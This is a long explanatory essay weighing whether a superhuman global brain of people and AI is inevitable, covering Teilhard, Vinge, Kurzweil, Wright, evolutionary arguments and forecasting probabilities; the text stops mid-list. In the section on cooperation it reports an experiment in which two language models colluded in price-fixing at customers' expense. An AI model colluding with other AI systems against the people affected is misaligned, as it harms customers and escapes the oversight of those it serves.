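# Is a superhuman networked intelligence inevitable, and how well can technological change be predicted?

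## What exactly is said to be inevitable?

Networked intelligence is problem-solving ability that belongs to a system of many linked people, machines or both, rather than to any single member. Research laboratories and stock markets both have some. Some scientists, engineers and philosophers argue that humanity and its computers are becoming one such system, with abilities so far above a person's that some proponents use the word "god".

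The idea is older than the internet. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, wrote in the 1940s of a "noosphere", a layer of thought that surrounds the Earth and grows more unified. In 2000 the American author Robert Wright argued in more secular terms that history pushes people into ever wider cooperation. Later writers added computers, and then artificial intelligence. They disagree about what is coming and how sure anyone can be of it. The weakest claim is that such an intelligence is possible, a stronger one is that it is likely, and the strongest is that it must come, or must come by 2045. The same author often moves from one of these claims to another within a page.

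### Three different predictions

The version closest to Teilhard's is the global brain. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, which grew out of a researchers' mailing list, uses the name for the network formed by all the people on the planet, their computers and the links between them. Nobody runs it, and its thinking, if that is the word, happens across all its parts at once, much as prices form in a market. People are working parts of the system, and it would cease to exist if they all stopped using the network.

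Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist who co-founded a research group on the global brain in 1996, claims much more about its future than about its present. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, he calls it a metaphor and concedes that humanity "cannot as yet be viewed as a superorganism". In *Return to Eden* (2013), he thinks it "likely" that within a few decades the global brain will have "pragmatic" versions of the divine attributes. It would know whatever we need to solve our problems (omniscience), be available anywhere at any time (omnipresence), supply any product or service at negligible cost (omnipotence), and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number (omnibenevolence). Theologians have meant a good deal more by those words, but this is still an enormous claim.

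Another prediction leaves people out entirely or almost entirely. It starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Writers disagree about how well it must do that work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks. According to an account of his views on the legal site JD Supra, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil sets it at the level of the best experts in every field at once, which no human has ever reached. So two people can expect the same events but give dates for AGI that are years apart.

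A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields. Genewein and colleagues compare it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence reliably does better than these experts, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The researchers stress that even this intellect would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since physics and the theory of computation limit any thinker.

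*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general ability might first appear in a patchwork of AI agents, each short of AGI, rather than in a single program. Agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser. For example, a group of agents could produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent takes the job and hands the search for company filings to another, a third extracts the figures from the documents, a fourth writes and runs code to find the trends, and the first assembles the answer. If a whole economy of agents worked this way, AGI would be what the paper calls a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

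If AI agents hire people for narrow jobs but set the goals themselves, Tomašev and colleagues still count the result as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense". They admit that including human help could make the notion trivial, because a mixture of people and AI can already do most things that people can do. This hybrid differs from a global brain mainly in who sets the objectives.

Kurzweil predicts that humans will merge with computers, which he describes as "an extension of us" rather than competitors (EDRM, *Ray Kurzweil's New Book*, 2024). In a passage of his 2024 book quoted in Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he predicts that around 2045 brain–computer interfaces will expand the human neocortex, the outer part of the brain, with "layers of virtual neurons" in the cloud. He told WNYC Studios that the non-biological part of this hybrid will come to predominate, and that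 by 2045 the combined intelligence of humans and machines will have grown a billionfold. He calls this the singularity.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues point out that exponential growth, which proceeds at a constant rate, never reaches infinity in finite time. Hyperbolic growth does, at least in theory, because its rate rises with the quantity. Most people who talk about the singularity use the word more loosely, to mean machine-driven progress so fast that earlier ways of predicting events fail. A person can think the mathematical version absurd and still expect Kurzweil's merger, or accept the first and doubt the second.

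The three predictions can also conflict. *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a reply published in the same book as Heylighen's chapter, calls a benevolent global brain "plausible" but finds no strong argument that it is "particularly likely", since individual AGI systems might become superintelligent and dominant before a flourishing global brain had time to emerge. An argument that some superhuman intelligence is coming could therefore count against the prediction of a global brain.

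### Vinge's four routes

Several of these strands meet in an essay that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which technology might produce intelligence greater than ours:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
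- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself.

He took the network route seriously at a time when few people had used the internet. He thought the computer systems of the day would break down under their own complexity without the Usenet "group mind", the worldwide discussion boards where administrators swapped fixes. He judged the internet to be the fastest-moving of the projects he listed for amplifying human intelligence, and thought it might bring on the singularity first. He also expected amplifying human minds to be easier than building AI from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in people.

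The network route leads to something like the global brain, and the interface route leads to something like Kurzweil's merger. The first entry on the list is machine superintelligence, which may or may not be networked. Improving biological brains doesn't require a network. So if the essay's argument succeeds, it supports the broad claim that some superhuman intelligence will appear, but gives much less support to any particular kind.

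Vinge argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because any country or company that held back would only ensure that a competitor got there first. But he opened the same part of the essay by admitting that "maybe it won't happen at all", and after calling the event inevitable he added that "we are the initiators", free to set the initial conditions. These remarks are consistent, because he was unsure whether the Singularity was possible, thought people couldn't prevent it if it was, and thought they had some say in what its arrival would be like.

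### Five meanings of "inevitable"

Someone who calls a networked superhuman intelligence inevitable might mean any of these:

1. Nothing in physics rules it out.
2. It will come eventually, provided that research and development go on.
3. It will come whatever people choose, even if they try to stop it.
4. It will come by a stated date.
5. It will come in one particular form, such as a worldwide network with people inside it.

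Physical possibility is the weakest of these, and it isn't really a kind of inevitability. A bridge across the Bering Strait is physically possible, but nobody has built one. Vinge himself described how a singularity might be physically possible and still never arrive. Some researchers at the time suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If so, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Chip designs would then grow too complex for their designers, hardware progress would level off, and nothing would ever "wake up".

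Arguments that move from "possible" to "eventually" usually assume that anything possible will happen given enough time, which is true only if its yearly chance does not shrink too quickly. Suppose the chance that a superhuman networked intelligence arrives is 2% in every year from 2027 on, for as long as it has not yet arrived. Its arrival is then as good as certain in the long run. If the yearly chance instead starts at 2% and halves each year, because the easy discoveries or the money run out, the chance that it ever arrives is less than 4%. An argument for "eventually" therefore has to show that the yearly chance will not dwindle like this, and showing that such an intelligence is possible does not establish that.

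The condition "provided that research and development go on" is also a large one. Decades of steady progress in computing are evidence of what happens when companies and governments want progress and pay for it, but they are poor evidence of what would happen if the same people wanted it to stop. Getting from "eventually" to "whatever people choose" requires a separate argument that nobody could stop, or that enough others would carry on. Vinge's appeal to competition is one such argument. The FAQ of the Principia Cybernetica Web makes another, that those who join an emerging global brain will gain such an advantage that the rest must follow. But the FAQ says only that it "seems likely" that something similar to a global brain "will necessarily evolve", wanted or not, so it presents the inevitability itself as likely rather than certain. A few answers later, it admits that nobody knows what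 the future of humanity will be.

Predicting a date claims more than predicting eventual arrival. With the steady 2% chance each year, arrival is certain in the long run, but the chance that it happens by the end of 2045 is only about 32%. A dated prediction also needs an event that people could recognise. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival. They suggest testing whether a network of agents routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects. A network could pass that test gradually, so two honest observers might choose dates years apart.

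Several recent authors hold that the future of AI is collective. *Holos* (2026) presents interaction among many specialised agents as an "arguably more plausible" path to AGI than one ever-larger model. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) makes the stronger claim that transformative AI is reachable, but only as a collective. Even if this condition is correct, it is not evidence that anyone will meet it. Genewein and colleagues count collectives as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, along with larger versions of existing systems, new kinds of AI, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. More than one of these could happen at the same time.

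A stronger claim implies the weaker ones. If a global brain were certain by 2045, then some networked intelligence would be certain eventually, and therefore possible. The reasoning goes wrong only when someone uses evidence for a weaker claim, such as that AI agents work well in teams, to support a stronger one.

### Why specific predictions are fragile

Suppose Kurzweil's merger needs five things: computing must keep getting cheaper, scientists must understand intelligence far better than they do now, engineers must build a safe, fast link to the brain, many people must want one, and governments must allow it. Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* lists the first two as requirements, along with a better understanding of how humans could merge with technology. The link would also be difficult to build. Vinge thought that adding a high-bandwidth connection to the brain's existing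 pathways, instead of tapping into one of them, made the problem "vastly more intractable".

Now give each condition a generous 90%, and suppose that they are independent, meaning that news about one tells you nothing about the rest. The chance that all five hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

or about 59%. Every step looked nearly safe, and the whole is not much better than a coin toss. With ten such conditions it would be about 35%.

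Having several routes to the same end has the opposite effect. Suppose there are four independent routes to some superhuman intelligence, each with a 40% chance of success. The chance that all four fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 87%, even though each route on its own would probably fail. So a person can sensibly be confident that some superhuman intelligence will be created somehow, while doubting each particular kind. Vinge was relying on reasoning like this when he called the existence of several routes "another reason for having confidence".

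Both results assume independence, which the real cases lack. According to Vinge, his first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, and a later annotated reprint of his essay adds that the biological route does too, indirectly. Suppose the hardware has a 50% chance of arriving. If it arrives, each route has an 80% chance of working, independently of the others, and if it doesn't, none works. Each route still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 87% to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2⁴), or about 50%. If the routes always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 40%, the same as for a single route.

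The same kind of link raises the chance that every condition in a chain holds. Cheaper computing would probably speed up brain research as well, so the joint chance for the merger is likely to be above 59%. If all five conditions held or failed together, it would be 90%. Meeting one condition might also make another less likely. For instance, faster improvement in machines may make governments keener to restrict them. In the worst case, where no two conditions ever fail together, the joint chance drops to 50%.

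Engineers face this problem whenever they rely on backups. Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of protection against dangerous behaviour by groups of AI agents, but they say the layers provide a robust defence only if their failures are "largely uncorrelated". All the percentages for the merger and the routes are invented. Anyone making real estimates would have to work out how much the routes or conditions depend on each other before multiplying their probabilities, and a list of them doesn't show this.

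### What a forecaster's date means

People who forecast the dates of such events often give a median. For one forecaster, this is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. For a group, it is the middle forecast when all are listed in date order. The person who believes in a steady 2% chance a year from 2027 has a median of about 2060, but also sees close to a one-in-three chance of arrival by 2045 and about a one-in-four chance that nothing has happened by 2095. Another forecaster with the same median might be nearly sure that the event will fall between 2055 and 2065. Reporting only the median hides this difference. Genewein and colleagues give a reason to expect a wide spread in AI forecasts. When growth compounds, small errors in the estimated rate quickly become large, and the median "may not be very informative for decision-making".

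A forecaster's percentages deserve trust if they are well calibrated, which means, for example, that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. A single forecast can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because a 70% chance allows for either outcome. Judging calibration takes a long list of predictions with stated probabilities and known outcomes. "Inevitable" literally means a 100% chance, so a well-calibrated forecaster who uses the word must be right every time.

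## Does evolution lead towards a planetary mind?

The oldest argument that a networked intelligence is inevitable starts with the history of life. About four billion years ago, the most complicated living things on Earth were molecules that copied themselves. Cells followed, then bodies made of many cells, then societies, and now eight billion people trade and talk around the world. At each stage, small units joined into a larger one that could do things they couldn't do separately. On this view, the next such unit will be the whole planet.

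A list of past mergers doesn't establish that another is coming. Anyone who claims that the next one is inevitable also has to explain what made the units join, show that the same cause is still at work, and show that it will produce a whole that thinks, not just a large system. Writers who make the argument mostly agree on which mergers happened but disagree about what caused them.

### What is supposed to drive it

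Teilhard put the cause in matter itself. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, the year he died, he proposed that matter tends to form more complex arrangements, and that the more complex an arrangement is, the more conscious it is. In his view even an atom had a faint inner side, so mind did not have to appear from nothing and only became more concentrated, first in nervous systems and then in human thought. Because the Earth is a sphere, people who spread out across it eventually meet, and growing numbers and better communications then press them together. The process ends at what he called the Omega Point, the union of all minds with God. He thought humanity would get there "not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly", though the distinction is unclear.

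In a 1961 review, the biologist Peter Medawar dismissed most of Teilhard's book as nonsense. Wright (2023), in *How Right Was Teilhard?*, lists the features that critics find unscientific: a cosmic purpose, a built-in growth of brotherly love, and the inner side of matter. Wright thinks a scientific version can keep the essential parts. But nobody can measure the consciousness of a molecule, so only the half of Teilhard's law about complexity can be tested.

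Heylighen's account does not involve God. It uses the term "metasystem transition", which the physicist Valentin Turchin introduced in the 1970s for when several similar systems come under a new, shared level of control. The standard example is the evolution of animals. Cells stick together, then signals between them coordinate what they do, then some specialise in digestion or movement, and in the end none can live alone. Heylighen thinks people are somewhere in the middle of the same sequence, with the internet as the signalling system. *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021) discusses a "possible" transition in which people become the neurons of a planetary brain.

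Robert Wright's explanation, in *Nonzero* (published around 2000), uses game theory. In a zero-sum game such as poker, players can win only what others lose, while in a non-zero-sum game all the players can gain or all can lose. Two villages, one with salt and one with spare grain, can both gain by trading if each knows what the other has and trusts it to deliver. Wright argues that technologies such as writing, money and roads keep making communication and trust easier, so ever larger groups can gain from cooperating. War also encourages cooperation, because groups that cooperate well internally tend to beat groups that don't.

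His best evidence is a natural experiment. At the end of the Ice Age, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from each other. People in the Old World and the Americas then developed farming, cities, writing and states independently. The economist Michael Kremer pointed out in 1993 that the regions' technological ranking around 1500 matched their ranking by population, with the Old World first and Tasmania near the bottom. WisdomPortal's *Robert Wright*, a set of notes on one of Wright's talks, mentions this separation as a natural experiment and includes the line "Growth in social organization is inevitable."

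I would trust this evidence further than anything from biology.

The same species developed societies separately in different regions, with much the same results. But these societies had grown no larger than empires when ships connected the regions. They support the claim that large, well-connected farming populations tend to form states, but they can't show what a planet-sized society does next. The New York Review of Books summarized *Nonzero* as showing how much the mutual benefits of cooperation drove history, which is a much weaker claim than the "human destiny" of the book's subtitle.

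Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, made a parallel case for machines in *What Technology Wants* (2010). The title is a metaphor for tendencies that technology as a whole has regardless of what any inventor intends. His main evidence is simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for instance, filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Kelly concludes that kinds of technology, such as the telephone, are inevitable, but particular products, such as the iPhone, are not.

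Simultaneous invention shows that once the parts exist and people want the result, somebody soon takes the next step. Bell and Gray, for example, both had the telegraph to work from. Simultaneous invention shows much less about inventions many steps away, whose parts nobody can list. The sample is also biased, because historians notice what two people invented but have no record of possible inventions that nobody built.

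The computer scientist Ben Goertzel went furthest, writing in a late-1990s essay that a global Web mind was "coming soon". He expected intelligent programs to spread through the Web and, together with its users, form a single mind. He tried to build it at his company, Webmind, which ran out of money and closed in 2001, after the dot-com crash. In 2017 he launched a much more modest network, SingularityNET, a marketplace where AI programs can buy services from one another. The Web did become very important to AI, but as a store of text on which companies trained separate models. At least a quarter of a century after Goertzel's essay, the single mind he expected has not appeared.

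### What Wright thinks is bound to happen

Wright (2026), in *The God Test*, returns to the subject with a focus on AI. He compares Teilhard with the four researchers who in 1955 proposed the Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence. Teilhard expected technology to link human minds, and in 1947 he was already marvelling at "astonishing electronic computers", but he doesn't seem to have imagined that they might rival human minds. The Dartmouth group imagined machine intelligence without the planetary network. Wright combines the two ideas into a global brain whose neurons are partly people and increasingly AIs. He calls each language model a brain of brains because it has absorbed much of what humanity has written, so the whole would be a "brain of brains of brains" (quoted in Undark's *Book Review*).

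He also thinks evolution explains the machines themselves. Language models, he writes, "take shape by a kind of natural selection", which compresses into months what took biological evolution hundreds of thousands of years or more. The comparison is loose, because natural selection works on a population of organisms that copy themselves with random changes, whereas training usually adjusts a single model. The training program compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, calculates how each of billions of connection strengths contributed to the error, and changes each slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Undark found Wright's use of "mutations" for these adjustments particularly confusing.

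The comparison works better for results. In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast conversation with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), Wright points out that image-recognition networks developed edge detectors, as animal brains did, although nobody programmed them to. Selection in the ordinary sense comes later, when companies and customers choose which models to keep using.

Wright calls the global brain "necessary", but he explains that he means necessary "from the human point of view", because he sees no realistic alternative that would protect our interests. That is a claim about what people need, and it doesn't imply that they will get it. The podcaster Kaiser Kuo was therefore asking two different questions in *But China!* when he asked why a global brain was necessary and also "kind of inevitable".

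Elsewhere the book does make the stronger claim. The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, another podcast interview, quotes it: "There's going to be a global brain in the end." According to the book, we can build it slowly and cooperatively, or throw it together in a crisis. Asked about the passage, Wright connected it with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single mechanism that coordinates the whole world. This could be a decentralised democracy, a totalitarian state or rule by AI. Wright said that one of these outcomes was "very likely", which is less certain than the book's prediction.

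"Very likely" also fits the rest of his argument better. Wright told Rozenshtein that a race to superintelligence could tempt the country slightly behind to attack first, and that both countries he had in mind have nuclear weapons. A bad enough war would leave no global brain. He is more definite about AI itself, writing that "we can be sure that there's much more to come". He also told The Cognitive Revolution that even a pause in training new models wouldn't stop progress altogether.

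Wright leaves open what kind of global brain it will be, who will control it and whether people will enjoy being part of it. In *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he compares the situation to the Bible's conditional offers of salvation, because good things can happen only if humanity forms a cohesive global community. He also leaves open whether a god-like machine will arrive. The book's closing thought begins "If a silicon god does arrive", and Wright told Rozenshtein that the book's title refers mainly to the kind of test a god might set. Bayesian Investor, in the blog review *The God Test* (2026), instead reads him as saying that the world is about to create God.

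Reviewers also make Wright sound surer about purpose than he is. The New Republic describes him as convinced that evolution has both a direction and a purpose. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the direction is clear but "doesn't mean there's a purpose". He considers purpose a reasonable hypothesis, and mentions the physicist Lee Smolin's speculation that universes might undergo a kind of natural selection. Undark still finds a tension between this openness and his strictly material account of how the global brain develops, and quotes his admission that "things aren't so easy" for people in his position. This tension matters less for inevitability than it might seem, because without a purpose the prediction would just have to rest on ordinary causes.

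### Does evolution have a direction?

The New Republic calls Wright's evolutionary story "mostly hokum". Bacteria, worms and algae are still here, many simple creatures evolved recently, and many complex ones died out. The objection is old, and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave its best-known version.

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould asked what would happen if we could rewind the history of life and play it again. He argued that an observer at the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 508 million years old, could not have picked which of its strange animals would leave descendants. He thought small accidents early on would have led to very different life later, and that a replay would almost certainly not produce humans.

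In *Full House* (1996), Stephen Jay Gould explained how life could become more complex without anything pushing it that way. He used the analogy of a drunk staggering along a pavement with a wall on his left and a gutter on his right. Each step is as likely to go left as right, but the wall stops him from going further left, so he eventually ends up in the gutter. Life similarly started near a lower limit of complexity, because nothing much simpler than the first cells could live, so there was only room for it to become more complex.

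Suppose a walker starts at a wall and tosses a fair coin to decide the direction of each step, except that he always steps away when he is against the wall. After 100 steps he is on average about 8 steps out, and after 10,000 steps about 80, because the average distance grows only with the square root of time. In a large crowd of such walkers, the record distance keeps rising while most walkers stay fairly close to the wall. Life looks rather like this, with bacteria still by far the most numerous organisms.

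Biologists can look for a push towards complexity by comparing ancestors with their descendants. Daniel McShea did this for the backbones of several groups of mammals in 1993 and found no bias towards greater complexity. He studied one body part in one class of animals, so his result doesn't settle whether there was a push towards more complex brains. Wright suggests that competition within species provided a push by rewarding cleverness and deceit.

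Simon Conway Morris, who did some of the Burgess Shale research that Gould celebrated, drew the opposite conclusion from the history of life. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected cases of convergence, where unrelated lineages arrive at the same design. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately. Sabre-toothed predators appeared among both placental mammals and relatives of the marsupials. Crows, dolphins and apes each developed large brains and flexible behaviour. Conway Morris argued that only a limited number of designs work, so evolution keeps finding them, and something like a human was bound to appear eventually. Wright gave similar evidence on The Cognitive Revolution, noting that wings, eyes and multicellular bodies each evolved repeatedly.

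An experiment on bacteria suggests that each man was partly right. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor. All twelve became better at growing in his flasks, and their cells grew larger, as one would expect from convergence. But after about 31,500 generations, one population gained the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which the others had not done. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then thawed frozen ancestors of that population and let them evolve again. In a 2008 paper they reported that the ability evolved again only from samples taken late in the population's history, apparently because another mutation had to come first.

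We need to work out which steps towards a planetary mind are likely to recur, like bigger cells, and which are rare, like the use of citrate. Simple many-celled bodies evolved at least two dozen times. The complex cell, which all animals, plants and fungi share, seems to have appeared once. Language and technological civilisation have also appeared once, as far as anyone knows. We can't tell from a single case whether an event was inevitable or a fluke. Even Conway Morris thought life itself might hardly ever get started, which is why he chose the subtitle *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*.

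Our position in history also biases how we see evolution. Any species clever enough to write its own history will find an unbroken line of advances leading up to itself, whatever the odds were at the start. Scientific American's *Does Evolution Have a "Higher Purpose"?* accuses Wright of "neo-geocentrism", and this bias is the valid part of the charge. But it counts only against using our past as proof that we had to appear. Someone predicting a global brain from 2026 can take all the earlier luck as given, because humans and computers already exist. Likewise, even if Conway Morris is right that evolution was bound to produce something like us, that doesn't show what we must produce next.

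### A trend can stop

Even if the growth of human societies is real and Wright is right about its cause, that growth could still level off. After the dinosaurs died out, the largest land mammals went from roughly the size of a dog to more than ten tonnes. Felisa Smith and colleagues found in 2010 that this increase levelled off about 40 million years ago. Anyone who extended the early part of that curve would have predicted much larger land mammals than ever evolved.

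The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that the number of independent political units had fallen from several hundred thousand around 1000 BC to fewer than two hundred, and he extended the trend to a single world state. But the United Nations has grown from 51 members at its founding in 1945 to 193 today. Some of the newcomers were old countries that joined late, but most came from the break-up of empires. Over the same decades, the world became more politically divided even as people built the telephone networks, container ports and internet that connect nearly everyone. Teilhard did not expect this combination. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* notes that he thought mass communications would end national enmities, and calls the prophecy "premature".

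The answer also depends on what counts as a global brain. Wright told The Cognitive Revolution that the global market is "kind of a global brain", because it moves resources to where people need them. If that is enough, the prediction came true long ago, and it is safe to call it inevitable. Predicting a worldwide system with common goals and abilities far beyond any person's is a much bigger claim. The growth from villages to world trade is compatible with that claim but gives it little support.

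### What it takes for many to become one

Biologists have studied the earlier mergers closely enough to say what made them possible. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave them their name in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). In their central cases, units that could once reproduce independently can afterwards reproduce only as part of a larger whole; a liver cell, for example, leaves no descendants of its own outside the body.

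The difficulty is cheating. A cell that takes food from its neighbours and puts everything into multiplying will outgrow the honest ones, at least for a while. William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when natural selection favours helping anyway. The condition is

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to whoever receives the help, and r is how closely related the two are. Suppose help costs 1 and is worth 3. Between genetically identical cells, r is 1, and 3 is greater than 1, so helping spreads. Between full siblings, r is a half, and 1.5 still beats 1. Between first cousins, r is an eighth, and 0.375 doesn't.

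Animals meet the condition by starting life as a single fertilised egg, so all the cells in a body are almost genetically identical. Even then, cancer can arise when mutant cells multiply at the body's expense, and bodies have elaborate defences against it. Honeybees rely partly on policing. Workers can lay eggs that would become males, but other workers eat nearly all of them. Unrelated partners can merge too. The complex cell began when one microbe took in another, whose descendants are the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy. Mitochondria pass from mother to child inside the egg, so they do well only if the host does. They have also lost most of their genes and can't live outside the cell. People who merged with machines might become similarly dependent.

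World society meets some of these conditions. People specialise, and they depend on each other so heavily that hardly any city could feed itself for a month. But most people are not close relatives, everyone reproduces separately, and a person or a country can do very well at others' expense. In 1995 Heylighen and the psychologist Donald Campbell listed mutual monitoring, inner restraint, law and markets as the things that hold human groups together instead. All four work reasonably well inside a functioning state. Law is much weaker between states, because no world police force can make a great power obey.

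Cooperation can fail even when a game is non-zero-sum and both sides would gain from cooperating. Suppose two countries each earn 3 if both limit their fishing and 1 if neither does. If only one limits its fishing, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. Each country earns more by not limiting its fishing, whatever the other does, so both can easily end up with 1 instead of 3.

Thousands of copies of one AI model can have conflicting goals, even though they are more alike than any two cells, because a copy's goals depend largely on who is using it. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller, the two are opponents. Wright told The Cognitive Revolution about an experiment in which two language models each had to maximise revenue from selling widgets and were free to talk to each other. They settled into what was in effect a price-fixing scheme. The models cooperated at the customers'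 expense, much as the cells of a tumour grow at the expense of the body.

The market Wright describes would make the problem worse. He writes that "Evolution asks not what traits are possible, but what traits get selected", and he expects customers to choose agents that hide their owners' weak bargaining positions and are good at sensing power. If he is right, selection among AI products will favour agents that serve one user against another. The major transitions instead required some way of stopping the parts from profiting at the expense of the whole.

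A further problem for Wright's prediction is that the competition that produced the earlier levels is missing at the planetary one. Well-organised bodies replaced loose clumps of cells because there were many of each, and the better ones left more descendants. In *Nonzero*, rivalry between groups has a similar effect, because outside enemies push people to cooperate at home. A planetary society has no competitors. Wright makes this point to Rozenshtein as a warning, since a world state that turned totalitarian would have no rival to challenge it.

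Wright proposes that AI itself could be the common threat that takes the place of the missing enemy. Publishers Weekly's short review, *The God Test* (2026), finds the book "intriguing but unconvincing" and quotes him as saying that "shared trepidation" can foster cooperation. The New Republic responds that nuclear weapons have threatened everyone for more than 80 years and have made people neither wiser nor more cooperative. That goes too far, since countries have signed arms-control treaties and there has been no nuclear war, but the result is not a world community. The essayist George Scialabba (2026) thinks Wright's case for international governance is obviously sound, but says the cases for nuclear disarmament and controls on greenhouse gases were too.

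Wright has a reply to the comparison. He told The Cognitive Revolution that people evolved to band together against an approaching enemy, and that earlier technological dangers never felt much like one. He said AI might, because it is a form of intelligence, but that he can't predict the effect. As early evidence, he pointed to official talks on AI safety between the United States and China and an American executive order on vetting powerful models, linking both to the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos. Talks lower the barrier of communication, but trust is harder to establish. Wright told Rozenshtein that checking what other countries are doing with AI requires more demanding arrangements than those for nuclear arms.

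## Can a network of people and machines be a superhuman mind?

A network whose members trust each other may still not think. For example, the world's postal services have delivered one another's letters under a common treaty since the 1870s, but people don't consider them a mind. To count as a single intelligence, a network has to pool its members' information, pursue goals over time, correct its own mistakes, and solve problems that its best member could not solve alone.

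Familiar networks meet some of these criteria. A market pools what millions of buyers and sellers know, but it has no goal of its own. An army pursues goals, but a general's mistaken belief can pass unchallenged down every rank. Science meets all four criteria fairly well, though a scientific mistake can last for decades. The hardest criterion to establish is that a network outperforms its best member, because this requires testing the members alone with the same time and tools.

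Pooling answers can work very well when members make different mistakes. Suppose each person in a group answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of five is right about 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98%. The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect in 1785. But if everyone relies on the same source and makes the same mistakes, 101 votes are no more accurate than one. And if people answer independently but are each right only 40% of the time, the vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Voting also can't produce a proof that no member can find.

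*Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an essay in the journal *Science*, argues that intelligence is social by nature. It cites findings that advanced AI models reason more accurately by simulating something like a discussion among several speakers. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) calls the inference from clever human societies to clever societies of AI agents "hollow", because groups can also become stupid together. Condorcet's jury theorem allows for both outcomes, since adding independent voters makes a majority more likely to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is right less than half the time.

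### Three ways to be superhuman

Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book of that name. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing thinker or institution across many fields. A quality superintelligence thinks better, as people think better than chimpanzees, which could not prove a theorem however many of them tried or however long they had.

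A global brain would be the collective form of superintelligence. Bostrom thought this form would do best on problems that split into parts that members can work on at the same time, such as searching a million documents, and worse on problems where each step depends on the one before. He also thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two. If so, a network of people and machines might produce a superhuman mind even if it were not much of a mind itself.

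Distance makes it hard for the parts of a planetary network to work together as closely as the parts of a brain do. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to cross half the globe through optical fibre. An ordinary computer chip completes some 300 million cycles in that time, so most of the thinking would have to happen locally, with occasional messages between distant parts.

### Do human groups have an intelligence of their own?

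People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues asked whether groups show the same pattern. They gave 40 groups of three people tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation between groups. It also predicted how well the groups then played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The members' average intelligence correlated only 0.19 with the draughts score, which could easily be chance.

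A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, found a similar factor. Groups scored higher on it when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when no one dominated the conversation. The cleverest member's intelligence mattered less than most people would guess.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested these claims on 312 people in 2017 and found instead that individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between their groups, and that turn-taking did not help. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from six samples and found little support for a general factor. They suggested that statistical artefacts, such as some groups making little effort on any task, could create the appearance of one. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others replied in 2021 with a pooled analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They again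 found that there was a general factor, and that how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did. Several of the researchers behind the original claim took part in this analysis, so it isn't an independent check.

The dispute matters less for a superhuman mind than it seems to, because Woolley's studies compared groups with other groups. A group can have a stable general ability and still do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone.

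### Are people already parts of a global brain?

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that many people are, or soon will be. Her argument has four premises:

1. AI keeps improving until there are "hyperintelligent" systems.
2. At least one of them is a global brain, a worldwide system that adapts as a whole and includes, or cooperates with, the leading apps and search engines.
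3. People become "dynamical nodes" in it.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

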